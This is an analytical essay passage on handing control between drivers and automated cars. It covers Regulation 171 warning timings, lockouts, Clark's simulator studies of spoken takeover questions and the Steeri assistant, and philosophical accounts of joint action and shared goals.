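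One remedy is for the car to yield when the driver resists. If it cut its stiffness in the first example from 0.5 to 0.1, the wheel would move to 5.2 degrees, close to what the driver wanted. But the car would also yield to a knee against the wheel or the jerk of a startled driver, and it cannot distinguish these from deliberate steering by measuring force alone. It could wait to see whether the force lasts, but during the wait it would keep opposing a driver who was steering deliberately.

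The car also has to yield gradually. If it suddenly stopped pulling, nothing would oppose the driver's 3 newton-metres and the wheel would swing from 3 degrees to 6. Regulation 171 similarly requires a supervised system to fade out its help after a failure, if it is safe to do so, and to avoid a sudden loss of steering support at the limits of its lane keeping.

The attraction for transfers of control is that a takeover could be gradual, with the car's stiffness falling to zero over several seconds while the driver's hands are already on the wheel. The same force would direct the driver and make the car's intention observable, but it would convey little about the reason. A driver who feels a pull to the right may attribute it to a crosswind or a sloping road and correct for it.

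### Warnings, stops and lockouts

A car can move the steering wheel directly, but it can only influence a driver's attention through signals, so it has to make those signals increasingly hard to ignore. Regulation 171 sets the latest time for each step of this escalation in a supervised car travelling above 10 km/h. The distances below are for a car travelling at 100 km/h.

| Latest moment for each step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
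|---|---|---|
| Request to look, or to hold the wheel | 5 s (139 m) | 5 s (139 m), or 10 s (278 m) if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s (222 m) | 15 s (417 m), or 20 s (556 m) |
| Order to drive without assistance | 13 s (361 m) | Not part of this sequence |
| Car starts its response to an unavailable driver | 18 s (500 m) | 25 s (694 m), or 30 s (833 m) |

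These are the original limits, and a manufacturer may act sooner or skip steps. They are much stricter than those of the most lenient 2017 cars that Carsten and Martens reviewed. Even so, a driver who looks down at a phone just as the lane markings come into view 200 metres ahead would reach the end of those markings before the car had to make the stronger request.

At level 2, the closest thing to a takeover request is the order to drive without assistance, which the regulation calls a direct control alert. It tells the driver to immediately resume steering, or both steering and speed control. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a safe stop. A car with driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes must also be able to move to a slower lane or an emergency lane on a motorway when that is safe.

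The last measure is a lockout, which disables the system for the rest of the drive when a driver stays disengaged for too long. The manufacturer has to design the car to do this at least when it has had to begin this kind of stop more than once. The lockout ends the next time the engine starts, so a driver can clear it by pulling over and restarting the car.

A lockout, if it works, directs the driver's later behaviour by penalising inattention. It does not make the driver more attentive at the time, and it takes steering assistance away from someone who has just shown that they do not watch the road. The argument for it is that such a driver is likely to be more attentive when they have to steer. These cars must have emergency braking in any case.

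Newer rules for eyes-off cars leave manufacturers more choice in how control is transferred. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. They include UN Regulation 185, which covers level 3. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a system must manage transitions between automated and manual driving and address foreseeable misuse, but the rules do not prescribe performance figures. Manufacturers instead have to make a documented case that the system is safe. One argument for this approach is that a sequence of warnings that suits one car may not suit another. A drawback is that drivers who change cars may find the warnings come in a different order.

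### Questions before a takeover

A warning can make drivers look up without helping them to find what they need to see. Clark (2020), in *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, tried to guide their eyes by having the car ask questions. (This is Jediah Clark, whose work is a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, and not the psychologist Herbert Clark.)

Sixty-five people drove a simulator built to resemble a Range Rover Evoque on a three-lane motorway at 70 mph. Clark analysed only the 30 for whom the eye tracker could assign at least half of the gaze data to an area of interest. Each driver went through 12 takeovers, six after one minute of automated driving and six after ten. While the car drove itself, they played Tetris on a tablet, and the car's displays showed a countdown.

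When the countdown reached zero, the seat vibrated and the car asked questions aloud, five by default. They included "What colour is the vehicle in front?" and questions about the lane, the speed and the fuel range. Drivers answered aloud, and the car repeated a question if the answer was wrong. After each trial, drivers could set the number of questions from one to ten, so they had some say in how the car directed them.

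Sixty per cent of the answers were in the view of the road, 35 per cent in the instrument cluster behind the wheel, 5 per cent in the head-up display and none in the centre console. The time drivers spent looking at each area correlated with these shares (r = 0.71). Clark calls this perhaps the most salient finding of the experiment and concludes that vocal guidance could be a robust way to direct drivers' attention.

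The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because every takeover included them. Drivers about to take control of a car have good reason to look mainly at the road, sometimes at the instruments and seldom at the centre console. That habit alone would produce a high correlation with shares of 60, 35, 5 and 0. In the minute after each takeover, when the car asked no questions, drivers again looked mostly at the road. They were steering by then, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that they favoured the road without prompting.

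The simulator also made the questions easier to answer without looking. Two of the six questions about the road were about corners, and the motorway had none. Another was about the weather, which was always dry and sunny, and another was about the lane, and drivers had been told to keep to the middle one. After a few takeovers, a driver could probably have answered all four from memory. The car also displayed each question on its screens, so some glances at the instruments may have been to read the question rather than find the answer.

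Clark's data might allow a better test. The car chose its questions at random, so the mix varied between takeovers. If it drew five different questions from the list of ten, about one takeover in 12 would have included none of the three that only the instrument cluster could answer (fuel range, electric range and the time), and another one in 12 would have included all three. If the questions affect where drivers look, drivers should have looked at the cluster longer when asked all three than when asked none. Clark pooled the questions over the whole study, which hides that difference. A simpler test would have been to add some takeovers with no questions.

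If the questions do work, their content matters. Drivers don't need to know the time of day to get past roadworks. None of the ten questions required drivers to look in the mirrors, but a driver who has to change lanes where the markings end most needs to know what is coming up alongside.

### Refusing to hand back control

Drivers who answered at least half of Clark's questions correctly took over more or less as normal. The car also handed control to those who scored lower, but gave them an extra warning first. In a stricter design, the car would keep control until the driver passed.

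There is some case for letting the car refuse to hand over control, because a driver who wakes with a start and grabs the wheel may be more dangerous than the automation. Regulation 157 already requires an eyes-off car to confirm that a driver who takes the wheel after a request is attentive. But a general power to refuse would conflict with the principle that the driver can override at any time. It would also depend on the car's assessment of the situation when that assessment is least reliable, since the car would have requested the takeover because it had met something it could not handle.

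A car that wrongly hands over control leaves an unready driver at the wheel, while one that wrongly refuses shuts out the driver, who may be the only one to have seen the danger. Refusal is easier to defend when the car can stop safely by itself. At 100 km/h, with 200 metres to the roadworks, it can brake to a stop in about half that distance. Refusal is much harder to defend when the driver has swerved to avoid a tyre that the cameras missed.

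In supervised mode the car has no such claim, because the driver is supposed to be in control all along. In either mode, a less drastic option is for the car to keep helping while the driver takes in the situation, for instance by steering lightly to stay in its lane, and to yield control as soon as the driver resists.

### Whether a car can direct a driver

Christoffersen and Woods wanted people to be able to redirect the machine, and Johnson and colleagues extended the idea so that the machine can also direct people. By their definition, an eyes-on request directs the driver just as pressing the brake directs the car.

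Pressing the brake pedal slows the car regardless of what the automated system would otherwise do, and engineers can measure the force required and the delay before the car slows. But a warning from the car works only if the driver gets through all four stages of Herbert Clark's ladder. Even if 95 per cent of the drivers who reach each stage clear it, only 81 per cent get through all four.

Johnson and colleagues' definition also includes being open to direction. Engineers can design a car to accept a steering input of 50 newtons, but they cannot design a driver to accept the car's advice. Training and better timing may help, but drivers can still ignore the car, and sometimes should, as when it tells them to watch the road while they are checking a blind spot.

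It seems reasonable to use "directability" for both directions, as long as this doesn't imply that the same kind of evidence is enough for both. A claim that a driver can direct the car should state a force, a delay and a list of conditions. A claim that the car can direct the driver should state what drivers must do, the time limit and the proportion who do it. Pressing the two buttons within three seconds and checking the next lane before steering are both responses to direction, but a car could be good at getting drivers to do the first and poor at getting them to do the second, as happened with the Dutch driving assessors.

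## Takeovers designed and judged by all three criteria

A driver who presses both buttons when asked but then steers without checking the next lane has done one part of a takeover and skipped another. To find where takeovers go wrong, a designer has to list their parts and work out what the driver and the car need from each other in each. Johnson and colleagues' interdependence analysis does this with a table.

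### The roadworks, step by step

Suppose again that the driver is reading in eyes-off mode at 100 km/h when the cameras detect that the lane markings end 200 metres (7.2 seconds) ahead. The analysis starts with how well each party can perform or support each step.

As before, yellow marks a step that would be more reliable with help, orange marks a step that needs help to succeed, and red marks a party that cannot help. The ratings here are illustrative. A real design team would base them on tests of its own car.

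| Step | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the roadworks | Car: yellow, may detect them late | Driver: red while reading |
| 2. Decide to hand over | Car: yellow, may misjudge whether stopping is safer | Driver: red while reading |
| 3. Get the driver's attention | Car: orange, can signal but cannot make the driver look | Driver: orange, must respond |
| 4. Rebuild awareness | Driver: yellow, may miss a vehicle in the next lane | Car: yellow, can point it out |
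| 5. Confirm that the driver is ready | Car: orange, detects gaze and grip but not understanding | Driver: orange, must supply the evidence |
| 6. Transfer steering and speed | Driver: yellow, may not complete the action | Car: yellow, can show what is missing |
| 7. Check the result | Driver: yellow, may be wrong about who is driving | Car: yellow, can announce the mode |

A driver who is reading cannot help with the first two steps. Johnson and colleagues met a similar problem in the robot competition, where the network delay let the operator contribute little to the robot's balance, so they put a large effort into making the robot walk reliably by itself. For the car, the equivalent is better sensors, a map that includes the roadworks, or a lower speed, because no display can make up for cameras that detect the roadworks too late.

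From the third step on, the driver and the car depend on each other. The next table lists what each must be able to observe, predict and influence.

| Step | Observability | Predictability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Driver can see, on looking up, what the car has detected | Driver knows which roadworks lead to a request | Driver can take over if the car has missed something |
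| 2. Decide | Car can detect whether the driver is awake and in the seat | Car can estimate how soon the driver will respond | Driver can ask for a stop instead |
| 3. Get attention | Driver can see, hear or feel the request; car can detect whether the driver looks up | Driver knows that the car will keep steering meanwhile | Car can strengthen the signal |
| 4. Rebuild awareness | Driver can see the traffic and the reason for the request | Driver can foresee the car's path over the next few seconds | Car can point out a hazard; driver can ask about one |
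| 5. Confirm | Car can detect gaze and grip; driver can see whether the car has accepted them | Driver knows what counts as ready | Car can ask again; driver can override |
| 6. Transfer | Both can tell who is steering at each moment | Driver knows when the car's help will stop | Driver can take the wheel; car can fade out its steering |
| 7. Check | Driver can see that the car is in manual mode; car can detect that someone is steering | Driver knows which safety aids remain | Car can warn again; driver can correct a mistake |

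As with the guide dog, meeting one of these needs often creates another. If the car points out a lorry in the fourth step, it has to keep steering while the driver looks for the lorry, and the driver has to know that the car will keep steering.

A control that drivers seldom use may still be essential. In the hose task, Johnson and colleagues issued 99 per cent of the robot's arm commands by dragging an on-screen model of the arm. They also kept the older method of moving each joint separately, and would have failed three of the five runs without it. Similarly, a driver who nearly always takes over by pressing buttons may one day need to take over using the steering wheel alone.

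### Asking the driver for help instead

The seven steps assume that the driver ends up driving, but interdependence analysis also requires the designer to consider other divisions of labour. Walch, Sieber and colleagues, at Ulm University, expect frequent full handovers to annoy drivers, and suggest that the car ask only for the help it needs, such as approving or monitoring a manoeuvre. Walch, Woide and colleagues tried this in a laboratory in *Cooperative Overtaking*. A slower car prevented the automated car from detecting oncoming traffic, and participants approved the overtaking manoeuvre on a touchscreen.

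This is similar to how Fong's robot asked for help with obstacles. *Strong Together* presents another collaborative interface for cars that reach their limits, but it is also motivated by the concern that drivers of autonomous cars lose the joy of driving.

The Ulm group recommends four basic requirements for cooperation between driver and car: mutual predictability, directability, a shared representation of the situation, and calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the car can do. The first two are the same as in coactive design. A shared representation requires more than observability, because two parties can look at the same scene and interpret it differently. Calibrated trust is an addition, and it matters here because a driver who trusts the car too much may approve a manoeuvre without looking.

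At the roadworks, the car could keep control and ask the driver whether to follow the cones to the left. This would avoid the transfer in the sixth step, but the car would still have to get the driver's attention and give them time to understand the scene. The driver's answer would also help only if the car lacked information, not if it needed lane markings to steer.

### How other professions hand over

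When the driver does have to take over, experience from other kinds of work may help. In a thesis, Clark reviewed how people hand over tasks in medicine, aviation, energy and other high-risk fields. The search found 799 sources, 87 per cent of them on healthcare. To stop healthcare from dominating the review, Clark kept only the healthcare sources whose abstracts mentioned handover strategies. Clark identified 19 handover techniques in the final 83 sources, which included 40 on healthcare, 20 on aviation and 17 on energy.

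A failed handover contributed to the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, but the outgoing shift did not tell the next one. When the next shift had trouble with a second pump, they restarted the first.

Clark assesses the techniques by a theory called distributed situation awareness, in which each party needs the knowledge relevant to its own role, and not a copy of everyone else's. Several of them also fit the three criteria well:

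| Technique | Sources discussing it (of 83) | Main contribution | Possible equivalent in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 54 | Predictability | The same signals in the same order |
| Two-way exchange | 29 | Directability | The driver can ask the car a question |
| Read-back | 10 | Observability of the receiver | The driver repeats the message |
| Clarifying who has control | 10 | Observability of the transfer | The car announces that the driver is driving |
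| Overlapping watch | 8 | Directability after the transfer | The car keeps monitoring and can warn or brake |

In read-back, the receiver repeats the message so that the sender can correct any error. If a nurse says "fifteen milligrams" and a colleague repeats "fifty", either may notice the mistake. Saying the words aloud may also help the receiver remember them. On Herbert Clark's ladder of joint action, a correct read-back is good evidence that the receiver has perceived the message, but weaker evidence that they have understood it. A driver can repeat "lorry on the left" without working out whether there is room to pull out.

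Some flight crews use two phrases to settle who is flying. One pilot says "you have control", and the other immediately replies "I have control". If no reply comes, the first pilot has reason to think that the other has not taken over. Each pilot also hears the other confirm the change, which makes it part of their common ground.

A car can do much the same without a conversation by asking the driver to take the wheel, detecting that they have done so, and then announcing "You are driving". The announcement would have been useful in Gothenburg, where drivers often failed to complete a takeover. If they had learned to expect it, they would have known from its absence that the car was still in eyes-off mode.

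The number of sources shows how much attention a technique has received, but it is weak evidence of how well the technique works. Clark notes that fields seem to have developed some techniques, including the one for clarifying control, in response to their own constraints or weaknesses. The people who use these techniques also have more training than drivers, and usually more time. American airline pilots need 1,500 flying hours to qualify fully, while Britain sets no minimum number of driving lessons. Handovers in NASA's Mars rover mission involved lengthy face-to-face meetings, whereas the driver at the roadworks has 7.2 seconds.

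### Two drivers in one car

Clark tested some of these techniques with a person in the car's role. Forty people, paired with strangers, sat in a simulator with two steering wheels and two sets of pedals, and passed control back and forth on a simulated British motorway. Each pair made 36 transfers. In the first six and the last six, they could say whatever they liked. In between, they tried four methods:

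- a checklist that the current driver read out and the incoming driver repeated
- the same checklist turned into questions for the incoming driver, such as what was in the left lane
- open questioning, in which the incoming driver asked whatever they wanted to know
- a 60-second countdown with no information about the road

Seven human-factors specialists devised the checklist in half a day. It began with an instruction to place hands and feet on the controls, then covered hazards, lane, fuel, speed, the motorway exit and the action required.

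Participants rated open questioning and the countdown less demanding and more usable than either checklist. In their comments, they explained why and also described what the checklists were good for.

| Method | Safer | Inefficient | Frustrating | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist with read-back | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Checklist as questions | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Open questioning | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
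| Countdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Participants who complained about the checklists mostly disliked having to confirm that they had received each item, and objected less to the information itself. One called repeating it back "annoying and time consuming". Nobody chose read-back when free to use any method.

The question checklist may also have affected the driving. In the first five seconds after the transfer, cars moved sideways faster with the checklist than with read-back or open questioning, although the overall difference between the methods only just reached significance (p = 0.042). Clark suggests that drivers had to search the road for the answers while preparing to steer.

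Trying the four methods changed how people transferred control when they were free to choose how to do it. At first, 85 per cent of these transfers consisted of a notice and an acknowledgement, with no information. By the end, this had fallen to 30 per cent, and the average transfer included 1.6 kinds of information, up from 0.39. Speed, position and other vehicles were among the most common subjects both times. Drivers may have learned that such information was useful, or they may simply have copied what they had just practised.

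Under open questioning, a driver who does not know that a lorry is alongside may not think to ask about it, a weakness that does not show in the method's ratings. The recurring breakdown that Klein and colleagues describe begins the same way. Clark recognizes the danger that drivers will not receive essential information unless they ask for it.

Clark did not measure awareness, so the experiment could not show whether any method restored it. The incoming driver had also been sitting in the same simulator, and usually only about a minute had passed since the last transfer, so they probably had much less to catch up on than someone who had been reading.

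### Three interfaces compared

The final experiment in Clark's thesis replaced the second driver with an automated assistant called Steeri. Forty-six people aged 22 to 75 drove on a simulated three-lane motorway at 70 mph and tried three interfaces. The conventional one, modelled on Super Cruise, a hands-free system sold by Cadillac, used coloured lights, beeps and brief spoken prompts. The second added Steeri, which spoke in full sentences and appeared as a face on a head-up display, next to a bar that showed who was driving and what would happen next. The third also let drivers question Steeri before a planned takeover.

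With each interface, participants made two planned and two emergency takeovers. Between takeovers, they read a book or used their phones for two to five minutes. In an emergency, the car told them to watch the road, and the automation switched off one to ten seconds later. Before a planned takeover with the third interface, they could ask as many questions as they liked and then say they were ready.

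Thirty-eight of the 46 participants ranked the conventional interface last, and 29 ranked the version that answered questions first. Both versions of Steeri scored better than the conventional interface on acceptance, trust, workload and communication. Adding the questions improved only the communication rating, and some participants liked the questions partly because they relieved boredom.

Drivers also steered less after taking over with either version of Steeri, which suggests steadier control on a nearly straight road. The effect was small, with the choice of interface accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in steering not explained by the other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared = 0.034). Participants had to stay in the middle lane, so the result does not show how they would have steered around a closed lane.

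The experiment cannot separate the effects of the three criteria, because Steeri made the mode easier to see, made the next change easier to anticipate and told drivers what to do, all at once. Its friendly face may have mattered too, and Clark acknowledges that the experiment did not measure its effect. An experimenter could test the criteria separately by building eight interfaces, one for each combination of supported and unsupported criteria. The comparison between the two versions of Steeri comes closest to isolating a single feature, the ability to ask questions, but that feature serves both directability and observability.

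A researcher also did much of the car's work, selecting or typing Steeri's answers, listening to the drivers and checking whether they were engaged before moving on. A person therefore helped with the fifth step, confirming that the driver is ready, which is the hardest step for a real car. The result shows that drivers like an assistant backed by human judgement, in an experiment that assumed they would cooperate with the car. Drivers might give lower ratings to a car that misheard a question or mistook a blank stare for attention.

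### What richer interfaces do for takeovers

Kim reviewed 25 simulator studies from 2013 to 2020 that compared takeover interfaces for cars that let drivers look away from the road. Most found some benefit from a richer interface, but quite a few found no significant difference, and a few found harm, perhaps because drivers had too much information to take in.

Urgent sounds were consistently associated with faster takeovers. Displaying the request on the device the driver was using did not change takeover time, nor did using augmented reality to overlay graphics on the view of the road. Explanations of the request, information about the surroundings and guidance during the takeover improved situation awareness.

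Earlier reviews had concentrated more on time budgets, what drivers were doing before the request, and the type of warning signal. Kim's selection also favoured studies that measured speed. She rejected 155 papers after reading them in full, 30 of them because they did not report takeover time. Her review therefore leaves out experiments that judged an interface only by what drivers understood or preferred. It would also have excluded Clark's final experiment, which did not measure takeover time.

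Kim's review and Clark's experiments both suggest that a loud, urgent signal gets drivers to act sooner, while a good explanation helps them understand the situation. A designer who wants both has to decide which comes first. Results for similar interfaces also varied between studies, so a design that works in one situation needs testing in others.

### Where the criteria compete

An explanation makes the situation more observable, but it can use up the time the driver has to act. At 150 words a minute, "The lane markings end ahead. A lorry is on your left" takes 4.4 seconds to say, and the car covers 122 of its 200 metres in that time. A driver who waited for the end of the message would have 2.8 seconds left. That is about the average takeover time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, so the driver would have no time left to change lanes.

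The order of information in a spoken message also matters. Steeri mentioned the event first and the action second, as in "You are required to take control soon, get yourself ready", so seven words, or 2.8 seconds, pass before the driver hears what to do. This delay is harmless a minute before a motorway exit, but at the roadworks the car would do better to sound an alarm at once, say "lorry left" while the driver is looking up, and give the reason later.

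Checks on the driver also take time. If each of the checklist's six items took three seconds to say and repeat, the list would take 18 seconds, in which the car would travel 500 metres. The car at the roadworks would have time for two items. A planned takeover with a minute's notice would leave time for all six, though the Southampton participants' frustration suggests that many drivers would soon want to skip them.

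Coordination put Johnson and colleagues at a different kind of disadvantage in the robot competition. DARPA scored teams partly on how little data they sent, to encourage them to make their robots independent. The winning team accepted a lower score on that measure so that its operator could stay involved, and finished with 95 against the runner-up's 99. It could make up the lost points by completing more tasks, but a driver cannot recover seconds spent on a checklist.

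Directability can conflict with predictability. In the Gothenburg car, the two-button rule led to incomplete takeovers, and drivers could end supervised mode so easily with the brake that they sometimes did it by accident. A control that responds to the lightest input is easy to use but produces surprises. Requiring a deliberate action prevents some of them, but may not work for a driver in a hurry. One compromise is to let the driver take over at once by steering firmly, and to require a longer press only when nothing is urgent.

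Standard takeover procedures also conflict with flexible ones. If the car always gives the same four facts in the same order, drivers learn what to expect and notice when one is missing. If it only answers their questions, they may miss something they need to know but didn't ask about. A car could do both by always announcing the nearest hazard and giving the fuel level, the weather and the exit only when drivers ask.

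### Beyond takeover time and collisions

Suppose three drivers each start steering 2.5 seconds after the request at the roadworks, and none of them hits anything. The first has seen the lorry and waits for it to pass. The second changes lanes without looking, and the lorry happens to be far enough back. The third sees the lorry but believes that the car is still controlling the speed, and avoids a collision only because the traffic ahead does not slow down. Takeover time and the number of collisions cannot be used to distinguish these drivers.

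The interdependence table shows that these drivers failed at different steps. A louder original request would not have helped the second or third driver. The second failed at the fourth step, rebuilding awareness, and might have benefited from a warning about the next lane. The third failed at the seventh step, checking the result, and needed to be told that speed control had switched off.

Experimenters can measure these differences. To test observability, they can pause the simulator two seconds after a takeover and ask the driver which vehicles are nearby and who is controlling the speed. To test predictability, they can ask what the car will do next, then resume the simulation to check the answer. For directability, they can count how often a driver's correction changed the car's path in time, or how often a warning made the driver look in the correct mirror. They can also compare the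 car's readiness assessments with the driver's own answers to get an error rate for the fifth step.

Such measures should be used alongside takeover times and crash data. Drivers in Clark's two-person study said the question checklist made the transfer safer, but their cars moved sideways faster just afterwards. If the study had measured only what drivers knew about the road, the checklist might have seemed successful.

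## Do the criteria assume a shared goal?

A readiness check helps a driver who wants a safe takeover, but a driver who wants to finish an email may treat it as something to get past. Many of the original examples of observability, predictability and directability involved flight crews and robot operators, whose employers gave them a shared task. Drivers and cars have no employer to do this, so it is not obvious that the criteria apply to them.

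The case for applying them to cars anyway has four steps:

1. The criteria matter because the parties to a joint activity depend on each other.
2. Parties to a joint activity have committed themselves to some alignment of their goals.
3. A driver and an automated car are parties of this kind.
4. So a car that does better on the criteria will have better transfers of control.

The claim about dependence is the least controversial, since neither driver nor car can complete a takeover alone. But dependence does not imply goodwill, as when two drivers meet head-on in a narrow lane and neither can pass until one reverses. Each depends on the other, but each may want the other to reverse. The argument therefore also needs the claim about goals, and much depends on what "some alignment" means.

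### The same end, or just not getting in the way

In the strong sense of a shared goal, the parties want the same outcome, as a surgical team wants the patient to recover. In the weak sense, each party has its own goals and agrees not to obstruct the other's.

Klein and colleagues mostly defend something close to the weak reading. They reject definitions of coordination that require a common goal, including one Klein published in 2001, because such definitions don't fit ordinary traffic. Drivers on a highway "almost surely" have no overriding common goal apart from protecting themselves, and they are not carrying out a plan together. They coordinate so that each can have a safe journey. To do this they need the Basic Compact, a usually tacit agreement to coordinate in which people give up some short-term aims for longer-term ones. Klein and colleagues think even two people in an angry argument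 keep to a Compact as long as both want the argument to continue.

The weak reading still rules out leaving an agreement without a signal. Klein and colleagues see the danger there, because the other party goes on acting as if the agreement still held. A driver rushing someone to hospital, for example, may have good reason to stop following the usual rules, but should put on the hazard lights so that others know not to rely on the driver to follow them.

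However, they require an automated agent to "understand and accept the joint goals of the enterprise", which no highway driver has to do. They were probably thinking of agents that work for an organisation with shared goals, such as a space agency. A private car has no such enterprise, except perhaps the journey itself.

Herbert Clark's theory allows for both shared and private goals. *Joint Activity* (1999), a summary of the theory, gives the example of two teenagers working up to a first kiss. The kiss is their joint public goal, but their private goals may differ. Clark's 2025 encyclopedia entry, also called *Common ground*, uses the example of a tennis match. The players must share the rules, a view of the court and a commitment to the current game, although each is trying to beat the other.

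This distinction applies well to a takeover. The public goal is to get the car past the roadworks with someone competent in control throughout. The driver may also want to be home by six, and the car may be programmed to stay under the speed limit, which could make the driver late. The two can share the public goal for ten seconds even if their goals for the rest of the journey differ.

### Bratman's stricter account

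The philosopher Michael Bratman would not count Klein's highway drivers as acting together. In *Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), he considers the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's example of strangers who walk alongside each other on a crowded pavement without colliding. The strangers adjust to each other in complex ways, but they are not walking together as two friends would be. Bratman attributes the difference to the friends' shared intention.

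*Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out his conditions for this, which include the following:

- Each person intends that they do the activity together, and that they do it partly because the other intends it too.
- Each person's intention lasts only as long as the other's does.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.
- They respond to each other as they act, in ways that keep them on course for what they both intend.

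In earlier work, Bratman also required the parties' more detailed plans to mesh. If two friends intend to drive to the coast together, but one means to take the motorway and the other the scenic route, their plans don't mesh until they agree on a route. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, explains that the activity must also have a description that does not presuppose cooperation. Hoffman finds this requirement somewhat superfluous, but without it the definition could become circular, because people would count as cooperating if they intended to cooperate.

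Bratman's account of what he calls shared cooperative activity also requires a commitment to support each other and the absence of certain kinds of coercion. Klein and colleagues, however, list coercion among the ordinary reasons for joint activity, as when a boss assigns people to a task. The difference matters in supervised automation, where some drivers may watch the road only because the car will otherwise give them repeated warnings and eventually lock them out. Klein and colleagues could count these drivers as parties to a joint activity, but Bratman might not call what they are doing cooperative.

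A driver and a car do not both have intentions like these, so they cannot act together if such intentions are necessary. But Bratman is looking for sufficient conditions, so a pair that fails them might still act together in some other way. He also has in mind small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else, which excludes a car and a driver who can switch off its automation at any moment.

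The standard for a shared goal can also be set too low. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both defect, each has predicted the other correctly and chosen the best response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gold and Sugden's objection that a well-known analysis by Tuomela and Miller would count this as a shared activity. It replies that, strictly speaking, the analysis would not, because it requires each person to intend to do their part. A sensible version of the weak reading needs a similar clause, because a driver and a car can anticipate each other's moves without having agreed to anything.

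### Cooperation as managing interference

The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc based his 1996 definition of cooperation on conflict instead, and did not require a common task. Two agents cooperate if each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and if each tries to manage the interference to make the individual activities, or any common task, easier. He allowed that one agent might meet these conditions more fully than the other.

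Interference is easy to find in a partly automated car. The driver and the car share a resource, the steering wheel. Their immediate goals interfere if the driver steers left around a fallen cone while the car steers right. Their procedures interfere if the driver grabs the wheel when the car is waiting for the driver to press two buttons, as in Gothenburg. A reminder on the display would be one way to manage that.

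Hoc requires each agent to try to make things easier, not just to avoid interfering with the other, but he doesn't require them to share a goal. His definition is easier to apply to machines than Bratman's, because an engineer can test whether a car detects and resolves a conflict over steering without first deciding whether the car has intentions.

*An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation*, which draws on air traffic control, adopts much the same definition. It also gives three conditions for designing a cooperative decision aid: the machine needs the know-how to solve problems by itself, it needs the know-how to cooperate, and there must be an organisation that fits human and machine together. In a car, these might correspond to keeping in lane, getting the driver's attention, and having clear rules about who drives when. A car that keeps in lane well may still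 be poor at getting the driver's attention.

### Koschmann's doubts about common ground

Shared goals help people coordinate only if each knows that the other has them. Klein and colleagues therefore include the participants' goals, and their commitment to the team's success, among the most important parts of common ground. Bratman's requirement of common knowledge serves a similar purpose.

Koschmann (2016) argues in *The Trouble with Common Ground* that this foundation is weak. He was commenting on a study of pair programmers that relied on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea of shared intentionality and, through it, on Herbert Clark's work. In his view, neither Tomasello nor Clark adequately explains how meaning emerges for each person, step by step, during an exchange.

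The Dutch driving assessors show how this could matter in a car. An orange screen probably meant something different to them after several requests with no visible cause than it did the first time. A list of the information driver and car share at one moment would not include that change.

Koschmann suggests starting instead from the sociologist Alfred Schütz's model of "motive coordination", in which one person's aim becomes another person's reason. I ask a question in order to get an answer, and you answer because I asked. Likewise, designers make a takeover alarm sound in order to get the driver to look up, and the driver looks up because it is sounding, perhaps only to make it stop. The exchange works without a shared goal, so Schütz's model is easier to combine with the weak reading than with the strong one.

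Koschmann and LeBaron had already gone further in *Reconsidering Common Ground* (2003), their study of the surgical recording. They concluded by urging researchers to look for ways to describe joint activity without the concept of common ground. *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW*, written for researchers in computer-supported cooperative work, defends Clark against such criticisms. It argues, with one case study as support, that most of them concern his account of spoken conversation and that his broader model of joint action remains useful.

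The reply is somewhat persuasive for cars, where many of the signals are lights, sounds and pressure on the wheel. But it doesn't fully answer the point about meaning, since a driver can reinterpret a light from one takeover to the next as easily as a word. This criticism applies less to the three criteria than to the Compact, because an experimenter can find out whether drivers noticed a change of mode without deciding whether they had common ground with the car.

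### Can a car commit itself?

Even the weak reading involves an undertaking, and it is unclear whether a car can give one. A car has goals in the modest sense that its software steers towards some outcomes and away from others. An engineer might, for example, have it choose the path with the lowest cost

J = e² + wa²

where e is the distance from the middle of the lane in metres, a is the sideways acceleration, and w is a weight that sets how much smoothness matters. Suppose the driver would like to pass a row of cones half a metre off-centre, to give them more room. Being there costs 0.25, plus something for the sideways movement, while staying in the middle of a straight lane costs nothing. The car therefore stays in the middle unless the engineer has added a term for the distance to cones.

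The car pursues this goal reliably but has not adopted it. The engineers chose the formula, and a software update could change w overnight without the car breaking any commitment. For a car, then, "alignment of goals" can only mean that the formula ranks outcomes much as the driver would.

Misalignment of this kind can occur even when everyone wants the same thing. In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods (2000), described by Klein and colleagues, the pilots and the automation's designers presumably all wanted safe landings. The pilots had programmed a landing with altitude limits along the way, and air traffic control then moved them to the parallel runway. A human colleague would have known that the limits still applied, but the automation deleted them when the pilots entered the new runway. The only sign was that two indications disappeared. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed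 or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues concluded that no automation then available or expected soon could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They could imagine machines taking part as a young child does, with a literal grasp of language and little ability to anticipate. Machines have since become much better with language, so that part of the comparison is out of date.

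The difficulty about commitment remains. *Shared Intentionality*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, follows Gilbert in holding that a joint commitment entitles each party to rebuke the other for not playing its role properly. A driver can rebuke a car that stops steering without warning, but only a complaint to the manufacturer is likely to get a useful answer. When the car chimes at a driver who has looked away, it is following a rule that regulators and engineers wrote, and has not been let down.

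Herbert Clark thinks that people tacitly know this. In his 2025 entry he argues, drawing on work with Kerstin Fischer, that people treat an artificial agent as a real one of an unusual type, while knowing that this is a pretence. Such agents have no life history, profession or home town, so people can take less for granted with them. On this view, a driver can act as if there were a Compact with the car, and the two may coordinate well, although the car has promised nothing. The pretence becomes risky if the driver forgets that it is one and expects the car to look out for them as a friend would.

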